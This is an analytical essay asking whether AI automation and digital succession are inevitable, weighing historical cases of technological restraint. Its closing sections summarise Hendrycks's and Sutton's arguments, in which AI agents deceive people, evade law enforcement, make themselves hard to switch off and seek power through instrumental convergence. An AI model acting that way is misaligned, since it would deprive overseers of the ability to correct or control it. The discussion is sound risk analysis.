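The economist Robert Heilbroner argued for a more cautious determinism in his 1967 essay "Do Machines Make History?" He too thought that technology follows a fairly fixed sequence, because people often make the same discovery independently, inventions rarely leap far ahead of existing knowledge, and many next steps are predictable. But he regarded technological determinism as mainly a problem of one historical period, when market economies had unleashed technical change and the institutions for guiding it were still rudimentary. If he was right, better institutions would give society more control over technology.

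Nick Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture" is also conditional. It holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, but it doesn't specify when. The condition concerns scientific and technological development as a whole, so the conjecture would be false if people gave up AGI forever while continuing other research. The conjecture can't settle whether they could do that, which is the question in dispute.

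Both versions need an explanation of why people would keep going. Allan Dafoe gave one in a 2015 article, and later told 80,000 Hours that competition "forces us through" the door that technology opens. The article treats technological determinism as a family of claims that vary in how much they assert about technology's origins and effects. It also argues that determinists and their critics can both be right at different scales. A historian who studies one workshop over ten years will see choices and accidents everywhere, but those choices may not have altered the pattern across a continent over a thousand years.

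Dafoe explains the pattern by selection. Groups try different technologies and ways of organising around them. When one of these makes a group richer or stronger in war, its rivals copy it, lose ground or disappear. After enough rounds, the survivors resemble one another, even if every group chose freely. Dafoe calls this "military–economic adaptationism". Bertram, in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, proposes a Marxist theory with a similar mechanism, in which a higher level of technological development makes a culture or state more likely to survive but does not guarantee it.

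The speed of selection depends on the size of the advantage. If one of two equally rich countries adopts a technology and grows at 3% a year while the other rejects it and grows at 1%, the adopter will be about 10% richer after five years. The other country could tolerate that gap, but after a century the adopter would be seven times as rich. If the technology raised growth to 30% a year, the adopter would be three and a half times as rich after only five years. Barnett and colleagues think a nation that rejects AI will quickly fall far behind, which is closer to the 30% case. Their determinism about the next few decades therefore depends on a forecast of AI's economic effects, which nobody can derive from the technology tree.

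Selection also explains the spread of a technology better than its first appearance, because a country doesn't fall behind by lacking a machine that none of its rivals has. Countries may still race to build it for fear that a rival will get there first, but that fear depends on what they expect of each other, which agreements and inspections can change. Most of Barnett and colleagues' examples of failed control also concern spread. Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, for instance, came after British firms had started using the machines.

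The authors set aside nuclear power because it has good substitutes, and human cloning because its benefits would be slow to arrive. Drago objects that this narrows their original claim, that technologies appear almost spontaneously once the conditions are in place, to technologies with a decisive advantage. He suspects that they judge whether an advantage is decisive by the outcome, so any technology people managed to refuse can't have had one. They could answer this by specifying in advance how large and how fast an advantage has to be. "Quick, overwhelming" is a start, but it is too vague for any historical case to count against the claim.

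### Other accounts of technological change

In social constructivist models, social groups shape what a technology becomes. *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* describes these models as arguably the most influential in technology studies. *The Social Construction of Technology* traces one important school of this kind to a 1987 article by Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker.

Pinch and Bijker's best-known case is the bicycle. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s because it was fast and daring, but women and older riders considered it dangerous because it could throw them over the handlebars. Makers tried many alternatives. Air-filled tyres were first meant to reduce vibration, and racing cyclists laughed at them until riders using them began to win races. The low "safety" bicycle with air tyres then suited both groups and displaced the other designs.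 They concluded that no design was the best from the beginning, because people first had to settle what a bicycle was for.

Riders all over the world ended up with much the same bicycle, which seems to favor determinism. But the case still shows that a design can only be efficient for a particular purpose, and this counts against the idea that each problem has one efficient solution. *The Social Construction of Technology* describes research that takes this approach as largely "agency-centered" and says that little of it deals with structural factors. Competition between states and companies is a structural factor, so a study of how cyclists and makers negotiated a design does little to answer Dafoe.

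The historian Thomas Hughes took a position between the two. He argued that society shapes a technological system easily while the system is young, but that it gathers "momentum" as it acquires factories, trained staff, investors and political allies. One of his cases is the German chemical company BASF, which built enormous high-pressure plants to make ammonia, a raw material for fertiliser and explosives. After the First World War it needed work for its engineers and equipment, so it used the same techniques to make methanol and then petrol from coal. This petrol cost more than ordinary petrol, and in 1933 IG Farben, the combine that BASF had joined, secured a guaranteed price for it from the Nazi government.

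Much of the pressure to make synthetic petrol in 1933 came from earlier investments that people could have made differently, though to someone inside the company the technology might well have seemed inevitable. If Hughes was right, a technology can become hard to stop even if it was never inevitable, and it is easier to steer early on. This also gives developers who prefer one path a reason to build quickly.

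Economists use the term "path dependence" for cases in which early events affect which technology wins, and "lock-in" for the point at which switching has become too costly. Learning curves are one cause, because many products get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. Suppose an established technology costs $100 a unit, a new one costs $150, and each becomes 20% cheaper every time its total production doubles. Buyers who look only at price will never choose the new one, so it will never get cheaper. But if a government subsidises the new one until its production has doubled four times, while production of the established one has doubled once, the new one will cost about $61 and the established one $80. Buyers will then switch without further subsidy.

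Drago says this is roughly what happened with solar power. Governments and investors supported it before it could compete with fossil fuels, and their support helped make it competitive. A determinist could answer that cheap solar power was always going to arrive and that subsidies only changed the date. The date matters a good deal for climate change, because emissions accumulate in the meantime. But path dependence matters most when the alternatives could end up about equally good. An early lead will not protect a technology for long if its competitor is ten times better, and Mechanize claims that the gap is this large in the case of workers.

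### Must replacing workers beat assisting them?

Barnett and colleagues illustrate the claim with room cleaning. A better vacuum cleaner helps a human cleaner, but however good it is, cleaning a thousand rooms at once still takes a thousand people. A factory could build a thousand robots to clean the rooms without any people. They think the same logic applies to virtually every job.

This is a good argument about cost and scale, provided that the robots clean as well as people do. It applies less to jobs where customers want a human. Barnett himself, replying to critics of the essay, suggested that people might keep paying for human work in fields such as childcare. Laws can also require that a human make a decision or answer for it, and competition selects only among legal options. An unregulated competitor abroad could put pressure on such laws, but that pressure would be weak for childcare,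 which has to happen where the child is.

Drago agrees that companies are trying to automate everything, but thinks AI that assists people could compete. His company, Workshop Labs, is developing AI models that work for individual users, so he has a commercial interest too. He argues that workers threatened by automation will pay for tools that keep them employed. Because individual workers far outnumber large employers, the makers of these tools would get feedback and improve their products faster. He also thinks so few people can advance the frontier of AI that persuading some of them to build assistive tools could change what gets built.

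Drago recognises that his argument is weaker if automation comes first, because workers can pay for such tools only while they have incomes, so he wants people to act now. But he does not explain why a worker with a tool would stay cheaper than a machine alone once the machine can do the whole job, and he admits that he can't guarantee success. His remark that assistive AI was more useful was also about the agents of 2025, and such judgements quickly go out of date. He makes a better case that people can influence how long the period of assistance lasts than that it could last forever.

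### Could humanity learn to steer?

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, accepts that humanity is not a well-coordinated agent at present, but criticised the Mechanize essay for ignoring the possibility that it could become one. He argues that a civilisation able to form intentions and act on them could choose which technologies to develop. He therefore sees a race between people building tools for coordination and people building technology that makes human labour worthless.

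This fits Dafoe's theory better than it might appear to, because selection depends on competition and weakens to the extent that competitors can make binding agreements. A determinist can answer that an agreement would have to include everyone capable of building advanced AI, and that the temptation to cheat grows with the advantage to be gained. This is a serious difficulty, but it is a political one and could lessen as methods of inspection and enforcement improve.

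Kulveit also found an older comment in which Barnett described how humans might gradually lose power to AI. Barnett put the probability of this below 50% at the time, mainly because he thought people could use AI to predict it and find ways to mitigate it. Kulveit asked what became of that possibility in the 2025 essay, and suspected that people who have staked their careers on automation would work hard not to see a choice. Barnett replied that his views had changed less than Kulveit supposed, because he objected morally to AIs seizing power by force, not to people handing it over peacefully. His reply clarifies which outcomes he considers bad, but doesn't explain why people who can foresee an outcome would be unable to change it.

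*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to the essay, rejects its conclusion even though the author is a self-described "technodeterminist" who thinks, for example, that growing rice with shared irrigation produces different societies from growing wheat on family farms. The reply compares the arrival of advanced AI to the end of British rule overseas. Independence was bound to come to America, Canada, Australia and India because Britain was too small to govern them forever. But Canada and Australia separated from Britain slowly and peacefully, while Indian independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands, so even people who were certain independence would come had good reason to care how it happened.

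The same author argues that a faster transition gives society less time to adapt, so anyone who speeds it up has to defend that decision and cannot excuse it by saying the technology was inevitable. Barnett and colleagues also accept that people can affect the timing. They grant that barriers can delay a technology, and they urge readers to accelerate automation because it would bring medical cures sooner. If software engineers can hasten automation by joining Mechanize, they can also choose to work on something else.

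## Have societies refused or delayed a powerful technology?

Part of the determinism of Barnett and colleagues can be tested against history. They say that people can delay or regulate a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, but that forgoing it entirely "seems to be beyond our capabilities". They think restraint lasts only where a good substitute exists or where the advantage would take a long time to appear.

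Restraint can mean postponing an invention, refusing to use a technology one knows how to make, or keeping it from spreading to more countries. A ten-year delay is no evidence that anyone could have refused the technology for good, but such a delay would still matter to someone who thinks ten more years would make AI safer.

### Where the cases come from

Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists valuable technologies that she thinks advanced much more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, human gene editing and a good deal of medical research. For example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also describes delays that nobody intended. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that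 a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. She concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people tend to think.

AI Impacts, the research group that published her essay, has looked for cases more systematically. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* covers three that the group has investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It also lists chlorofluorocarbons, human genetic engineering and biological weapons as plausible cases that the group has not yet studied.

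According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, geoengineering could prevent $1–10 trillion of damage from global warming each year, at a cost of $1–10 billion. But climate scientists and activists have blocked most of the research. Deliberate infection trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. However, what benefits society doesn't always tempt the people deciding. It isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by selling vaccines a month or two sooner, and AI Impacts calls this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. AI companies, by contrast, expect to keep much of the value they create.

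Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, collected a wider range of cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). They include radiological "death dust" weapons, weather weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. In an AI case from the early 1990s, the US defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more applied computing. Maas also has a preliminary list of about 160 possible cases, many of which still need analysis.

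These collections can't show how common restraint is, because the researchers searched for examples of it. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* describes finding cases by brainstorming, asking other people and searching written work. Lists of multiple discoveries have the same flaw. Barnett and colleagues also chose their cases, most of which are failures of control.

Maas thinks the historical record makes restraint look rarer than it was, because people remember the weapons that states built better than the ones they didn't. Later observers also tend to assume that a project a state dropped would never have worked. He is probably right about both, but it is also possible to see restraint in too many abandoned projects. He attributes the decline of electric cars after the 1900s to buyers who found petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring. Touring was hard in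 a car with a short range, so the decline may have had more to do with the limits of batteries than with choice.

### Genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Some worried that a modified bacterium might escape and cause disease. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the biochemist Paul Berg convened seven scientists at MIT in April 1974. Their open letter, published in *Science* on 26 July, asked colleagues to stop such research until an international conference could assess the hazards. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied.

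The conference brought about 150 scientists to Asilomar, California, in February 1975. It ended the moratorium after seven months and replaced it with containment rules. The US National Institutes of Health then issued guidelines. *Pathogen Security* explains that these bound every institution that took federal money for the work and forbade certain experiments.

The scientists had their own reasons to hold back. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's recollection that they "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". They also gave up little by pausing, since the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* says that the techniques had no practical application yet, though significant ones were expected. This fits the determinist reply, because nobody was about to lose a market or a war by waiting. Asilomar is therefore a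 good precedent for a short pause among researchers who know one another, but not for refusing a technology. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, finds that local rules around Boston even helped the biotechnology industry operate there.

Restraint on human cloning has lasted longer. Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, after 276 failed attempts, and many countries soon banned the cloning of people. Nobody has confirmed the birth of a human clone. But Barnett and colleagues argue that cloning would take many decades, if not centuries, to give a country a meaningful competitive advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about one generation. That seems right. Most people who want children also have other ways to have them, so there is little demand for cloning.

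Heritable gene editing, which changes the DNA that a child will pass on, is a harder case for the determinist because the possible benefits are greater. Scientists and ethicists have treated it as a special category for decades. *Governing with public engagement* recounts that in 1982 a US presidential commission distinguished it from changes that affect only the patient. After the editing tool CRISPR made the procedure much easier, leading scientists, including some who had taken part in the discussions of the 1970s, called for a voluntary ban. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited embryos that became twin girls. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

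Grace thinks gene editing would make a country more competitive, and notes that countries have barely pursued it even without an explicit agreement. But a baby whose genes were edited in 2026 would not start work until the 2040s, so a politician who invested in the technology would leave the benefit to a successor several elections later. This delay may explain the restraint here as well. One scientist's violation did not start a race, which would also be less surprising if no rival stood to gain anything soon.

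The most recent case is mirror bacteria, which don't yet exist. Many of the molecules of life can take two mirror-image forms, and all known organisms use the same form of each type. Mirror bacteria would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria might be unable to infect them. The scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and recommended that nobody create them unless research showed them to be safe. Kate Adamala, a biologist who co-wrote the warning, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

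It is too early to call the effort to prevent mirror bacteria a success, because nobody has yet been able to make them and chosen not to. But the conditions favour restraint. No industry depends on mirror bacteria, and for most purposes chemists can make useful mirror-image molecules without building a living cell. The scientists also acted before anyone had built a company or a career on the finished product, whereas developers of advanced AI have already built both.

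### Nuclear weapons

Asked on 21 March 1963 whether he still hoped for an agreement to ban nuclear tests, John F. Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). In 1975 there were six or seven, depending on whether one counts India, which had tested a device the year before. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) lists nine today.

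Kennedy forecast that there could be as many as 20 nuclear powers "unless we are successful" in the negotiations, a condition people often overlook when they cite this as a failed forecast. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial test ban in August 1963, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. His estimate might have been too high even without these agreements, so the gap between 20 and the actual seven doesn't measure what the treaties achieved.

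Whether most countries that considered nuclear weapons held back depends on whether we count those that only explored the idea. Bleek, in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, finds that about 31 countries at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 launched one and ten acquired deliverable weapons. South Africa later dismantled its bombs. Maas writes that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 programmes they undertook or considered, and on Bleek's figures 21 of 31 countries (68%) stopped short of a weapon. But of the 17 that launched a programme, ten (59%) succeeded.

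Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons the true test of control, because they are orders of magnitude more powerful than the alternatives and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. They are right about the great powers. The United States tested a bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had followed by 1964. But most countries that could have built the bomb have gone without it for decades, even though its military advantage is as "quick, overwhelming" as any.

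A determinist can reply that countries such as Japan and West Germany could forgo nuclear weapons because they had American protection. Sweden is harder for a determinist to explain. It belonged to no alliance, ran a serious nuclear weapons programme and gave it up in the 1960s, though Swedish planners may have expected American help in a war anyway. Even if American protection explains every case, it was a political arrangement that governments chose to make, which weakens the case for inevitability. Governments might be able to arrange something similar for AI, for example by guaranteeing a share of the benefits to countries that hold back.

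Nuclear restraint may not last. SIPRI estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026 and reports that most of these states deployed new weapon systems during 2025. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces expired in February 2026. In May, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document at their review conference, for the third conference in a row.

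### Nuclear power

Public opposition can curb a technology that is already in use, as it did with nuclear power. AI Impacts traces the resistance to 1964, when opponents defeated a proposed plant at Bodega Bay in California. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, the year after the Chernobyl accident, and after the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close its plants. The United States limited nuclear power without a ban. According to AI Impacts, safety oversight there made plants about ten times as expensive to build.

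Part of this cost came from lost experience. Until about 1970, nuclear plants became cheaper as more were built, as solar power did later. As opposition and regulation reduced the number of new plants, engineers had fewer chances to try out designs and learn to build them cheaply. The high costs then discouraged further building. A delay can therefore sustain itself, at least when engineers learn mainly by building and selling the product. AI Impacts doubts this would apply to dangerous AI, since a company could keep improving a system in private.

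The determinist reply works well for nuclear power, because Germany could burn coal and gas instead. But AI Impacts estimates that forgoing nuclear power lost some countries $1–10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. It also points out that a regulator is blamed for an accident at a plant it approved but gets little blame for deaths from the coal plant that runs instead. Societies can evidently bear large losses for a long time when the losses are hard to see. France kept building reactors while Italy did not, and Italy lost some money to France, but the two countries remained economically comparable. If AI made growth rates differ as much as Mechanize expects between countries that adopt it and countries that don't, voters would notice much sooner.

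### Treaties on biological weapons and CFCs

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the Asilomar conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, employing tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and it was 1992 before Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military was responsible.

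The United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so a determinist could say that it gave up little. But the Soviet Union had them too and still violated the convention, so a substitute was not enough to produce restraint. A better explanation for the Soviet violation is that it was easy to hide, because the convention had no inspectors and a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons. Soviet leaders may also have assumed that the Americans were cheating. Restraint still partly succeeded, because most countries never built such weapons and no army has used them on a large scale since 1975.

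Governments had more success with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and soon afterwards they agreed to phase them out completely. Every member of the United Nations has joined. The protocol restricted trade with countries outside it and, from 1990, paid poorer members to switch, so countries had a financial reason to join.

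Pressure to restrict CFCs helped produce the substitutes for them. In 1987, many uses of CFCs still had no good substitute on the market. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when new regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it when regulation looked likely again. CFCs are therefore a harder case for the determinist than they seem, even though other chemicals can do the same jobs. A technology with no good alternative today may still get one once people have a reason to develop it.

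Violations were also easy to detect because CFCs mix into air that anyone can sample, whereas no comparable test would have revealed the Soviet laboratories. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Others later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell.

### Keeping a technology from others

In Barnett and colleagues' examples of failure, the technology offered a large advantage, and one party was also trying to keep it from another. Britain tried to keep its industrial machinery from competitors, Catholic monarchies tried to keep Protestant books from their subjects, and in the 1990s the United States tried to keep strong encryption from people it might want to spy on. In each case, the people being denied the technology wanted it and had no reason to fear it, so they evaded the rules. The Montreal Protocol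 and Asilomar, by contrast, were agreements among people who shared a worry.

The technologies also differed in what people needed to reproduce them. Smugglers could carry drawings of a machine out of Britain. Anyone could copy encryption software over the internet, and Barnett and colleagues say this is why American controls on it collapsed within five years. Making material for a nuclear bomb, however, takes an industrial plant that few countries have and that is hard to hide.

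This comparison is a problem for any theory that explains whether controls last only by the size of the advantage a technology gives. A nuclear bomb gives a state a greater military advantage than encryption software does, so on that theory controls on the bomb should have collapsed first, but they have held up far better. Advanced AI resembles both, since training a leading system takes a huge data centre, but the finished system is a file that a thief could copy.

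### Races that rested on error

Dafoe attributes technological determinism to competition, and the pressure to compete depends on what people believe about their rivals. In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl describe two cases in which these beliefs were wrong.

Albert Einstein, Leo Szilard and many of the scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Nazi Germany would get one first. But in June 1942 Germany decided against an all-out effort. Its physicists and the armaments minister, Albert Speer, thought a bomb would take three to four years, too late to affect the war, and the country needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The Americans did not know this and went ahead, spending 0.4% of national output on the project in 1944.

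In the late 1950s, American experts believed that the Soviet Union had a dangerous lead in intercontinental missiles, known as the "missile gap", and pushed for a crash programme to catch up. A secret intelligence estimate of 1961 found that the Soviets had four such missiles, all at one site, while the United States had about 40. Army and Navy officials had doubted the gap, but others sidelined them. Belfield and Ruhl argue that the programme brought forward the present situation, in which a false alarm could leave a president a few minutes to decide whether to retaliate or wait.

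The two cases differ in how avoidable the mistake was. Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists were right to press for the bomb in 1942, given what they knew. The stronger criticism is that work continued after it became clear, by late 1944, that there was no German bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was almost alone in leaving the project for that reason. By then the project had factories and a budget, and the bomb could be used in the war with Japan.

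One can also draw too much from these examples. Ord (2022) writes that all five major powers attempted the bomb during the Second World War, while Belfield and Ruhl say that neither Germany, Japan nor the Soviet Union had a "serious" programme. Both can be true if the other attempts were small, but then even a correct estimate in 1942 would have shown that rivals had some interest in the bomb. States also underestimate their rivals. Wohlstetter (1974) found that American predictions from the years after the missile gap regularly underestimated how many missiles and bombers the Soviet Union would have.

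Even if both sides would have built these weapons eventually, as a determinist could argue, the timing mattered, because the United States had the bomb early enough to use it on Hiroshima. And if Belfield and Ruhl are right that the Soviets could not have built their bomb so quickly without stealing American secrets, the mistaken race against Germany helped to create a real one with the Soviet Union. Governments could make the same mistake about a rival's progress in AI, since they find software harder to assess than missiles, and a country can easily exaggerate what it has achieved.

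### How advanced AI compares

Maas does not claim his cases make restraint over AI likely. He lists several features that helped restraint in the past but are weak or absent for AI, including strong public aversion, control of the technology by a single institution, and a long development path with no profitable product along the way. Unlike the developers of nuclear aircraft, who had no product to sell until the aircraft worked, AI companies sell the systems they build on the way to AGI.

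Controls on AI may also have less room for failure. AI Impacts notes that the risk from nuclear power grows roughly with the number of plants, so a rule that stops most plants removes most of the risk. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, controls that worked only as well as those on nuclear weapons, which nine countries have, would not be enough.

However, Grace argues that if an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill everyone, including its makers, it offers them no advantage and they have no economic incentive to build it. The determinist reply does not account for this. Developers might still build it by mistake because they underestimate the danger. Restraint would then depend on whether developers and governments come to agree about the risk, as governments did about ozone after 1985.

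Five features recur in the cases. None was sufficient by itself, and there are too few cases to say how much each matters. The ratings for AI are judgements, and most are disputable.

| Feature that favours restraint | Evidence from the cases | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Good substitutes | Helped with nuclear power. Regulation helped to create them for CFCs. Did not restrain the Soviet biological programme. | Weak (disputed). Barnett and colleagues think nothing can match full automation; Drago thinks AI that assists workers could compete. |
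| Small or slow advantage | Helped with recombinant DNA, cloning and gene editing. Absent for nuclear weapons, which still spread to few states. | Weak (disputed). The expected advantage is large and fast, but Grace argues that a system nobody can control is no advantage to its owner. |
| Visible violations | Helped with CFCs. Absent for biological weapons. | Mixed (disputed). Large data centres are hard to hide, but AI Impacts warns that outsiders may be unable to tell what one is computing. |
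| Concentrated inputs | Helped with nuclear weapons. Absent for encryption. | Strong for now. A few companies have the necessary chips and staff. How long this will last is disputed. |
| Shared fear | Helped with recombinant DNA and CFCs. Absent for industrial machinery and encryption. | Partial (disputed). Many developers fear catastrophe, but others doubt the danger or fear a rival's lead more. |

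## Must digital minds replace biological life?

Harris's friend also heard that digital life will inevitably replace biological life. The English novelist Samuel Butler made a similar prediction in 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. In an article quoted in *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, Butler wrote that "the time will come when the machines will hold the real supremacy". He thought people would bring this about themselves, because they depended on machines more each year and kept working to improve them. He expected humans to live under the machines much as horses and dogs live under humans.

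The roboticist Hans Moravec put more weight on competition in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He argued that societies that automate grow richer than those that don't, so none can put off automating for long, and that robots will eventually surpass people at everything. He thought of these robots as humanity's children, and suggested that people might keep up by transferring their minds into machines.

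In *The Artilect War* (2005), Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who worked on artificial brains, predicted a war between "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines, and "Terrans", who think such machines are too dangerous. He expected billions of people to die. Even if he is right about the war, the replacement of biological life isn't inevitable, since the Terrans might win.

Natural selection favours whatever survives and reproduces, whether or not it is complex or intelligent. Bacteria, for example, have done well for billions of years without evolving intelligence. According to Boudry and Friederich, many of the earlier predictions assumed instead that evolution drives life towards greater complexity and intelligence, so machines had to be the next stage. An argument that digital minds must replace biological life therefore needs to identify some other cause.

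### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton, the reinforcement learning pioneer who thinks we should not resist succession, offered such an argument in September 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates.
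3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

He concluded that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable" and added that it could turn out well or badly. Patel accepted all four steps.

Sutton called the steps "clear and sure to happen", and the conclusion that succession is inevitable depends on that certainty. If each step were 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%. That would be a good reason to take succession seriously, but it would not be inevitable with a one-in-three chance of avoiding it.

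The first step is true, but governments can agree on one matter without sharing a view of how to run the world. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Montreal Protocol on CFCs in 1987, while they were still enemies. Governments would be more tempted to cheat on an agreement about superintelligence, but a world government is only one possible way to deter cheating. The argument also requires the first step to stay true until the other three are complete.

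Sutton himself seems to think that governments could restrict AI. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports a 2025 speech in which he criticised calls to pause AI or limit its computing power. He preferred "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines with different goals work together for mutual benefit. If such restrictions were impossible, he would have less reason to warn against them, although he might think even a failed attempt would do harm.

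Daniel Faggella's podcast interview *Richard Sutton* is subtitled "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place". Sutton made a similar point when he told Patel that most people have no influence over nuclear weapons or even their own governments. This may be a reason to think most people have less to lose from succession than they suppose, but it doesn't show that the few people with influence can't prevent it.

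Whether researchers must reach superintelligence depends on the arguments about invention that Mechanize and its critics dispute. But even if the second and third steps are right, they don't establish when succession will happen. BetaKit reports that Sutton had put the chance of something resembling AGI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040. On those odds, it is as likely as not to arrive after 2040, and superintelligence and the transfer of power would come later still. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument and still support a treaty that delayed succession by 50 years.

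The second step is also in tension with the fourth. Sutton told Patel that people don't understand how their children's intelligence works, but will understand the intelligence they design and be able to change it. If they understand it that well, they should have a better chance of choosing its goals. The fourth step is more plausible if developers reach superintelligence without understanding it.

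### Does intelligence bring power?

The most intelligent people are often not the most powerful. The physicists who designed the atomic bomb did not decide where to drop it. Property, law and numbers also give people power, so a rich heir or a majority of voters can have plenty of it without being especially clever. *How to Count AIs* (2026) relies on these other sources of power when it discusses the "A-corp", a legal entity through which AIs could accumulate resources. Humans would keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and they could tax what AIs earn and give the money to people who lose their jobs.

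Differences between species make a better case for Sutton. Boudry and Friederich note that humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of all mammals by weight, a dominance they attribute to intelligence. They also cite computer scientist Stuart Russell's "gorilla problem": gorillas now depend for their survival on the decisions of a more intelligent relative, and humans could end up depending on AI in the same way.

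But people start with advantages over AI that gorillas never had over humans. People own the land, write the laws and decide how AI minds will work. These advantages may not last, because property and law protect people only while someone enforces them. A superintelligence that could outwit or persuade the enforcers might get around both, and we can't infer much about what it could do from the difference in intelligence between a voter and a physicist.

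An AI would also need a reason to try to replace biological life. *Instrumental succession* blames much speculation about AI on the assumption that advanced systems will behave like organisms. Natural selection shaped animals to pursue goals that serve reproduction, but engineers build AI, so its goals need not resemble an animal's. The usual reply, known as "instrumental convergence", is that staying in operation and acquiring resources are useful for almost any goal, so an AI might seek them whatever its makers intended. Russell's example is a robot that has to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. Boudry's Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) objects that this reasoning rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are related. At most, the reasoning shows that power would often be useful to an AI. How far the AI would go to get it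 depends on its other goals and the limits its makers have built in.

Sutton's fourth step could still come true even if no AI wants power. AIs that happen to gain influence might spread through competition, or people might hand over influence because they benefit from doing so.

### Natural selection among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes the argument from competition. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, they pass some of their traits to the next generation, and some traits make individuals more likely to survive and reproduce. AI systems meet all three, since companies use many different systems, copy the successful ones and abandon the rest.

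He imagines companies giving AI agents goals along with limits on how to pursue them. One company tells its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent has more options, so it tends to make more money, and other companies copy it. Managers check the agents' work carefully at first, but after months without a mistake they drop the checks to save time. Agents that deceive people or make themselves hard to switch off also tend to last longer, so later generations contain more of them. Developers could replace one generation of AI with the next in minutes, whereas a human generation takes decades.

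*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on the same argument, calls a trait "selfish" if it expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI that helps people develop a more intelligent successor that they understand less well is selfish in this sense, even if it has no wish to harm anyone.

Small advantages can compound. Suppose that 1% of the agents in use are ruthless, and that companies copy a ruthless agent 5% more often than a scrupulous one in each generation. After about 94 generations, half of all agents would be ruthless. If a generation lasted a month, this would take about eight years.

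Boudry and Friederich's main objection is that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions cover the breeding of dogs as well as the evolution of wolves, but only blind selection reliably favours selfishness. Dog breeders have selected for meekness and obedience, and they kill aggressive animals or stop them from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich think AI is still domesticated in this sense, because people decide which systems to develop and release. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself with slight changes.

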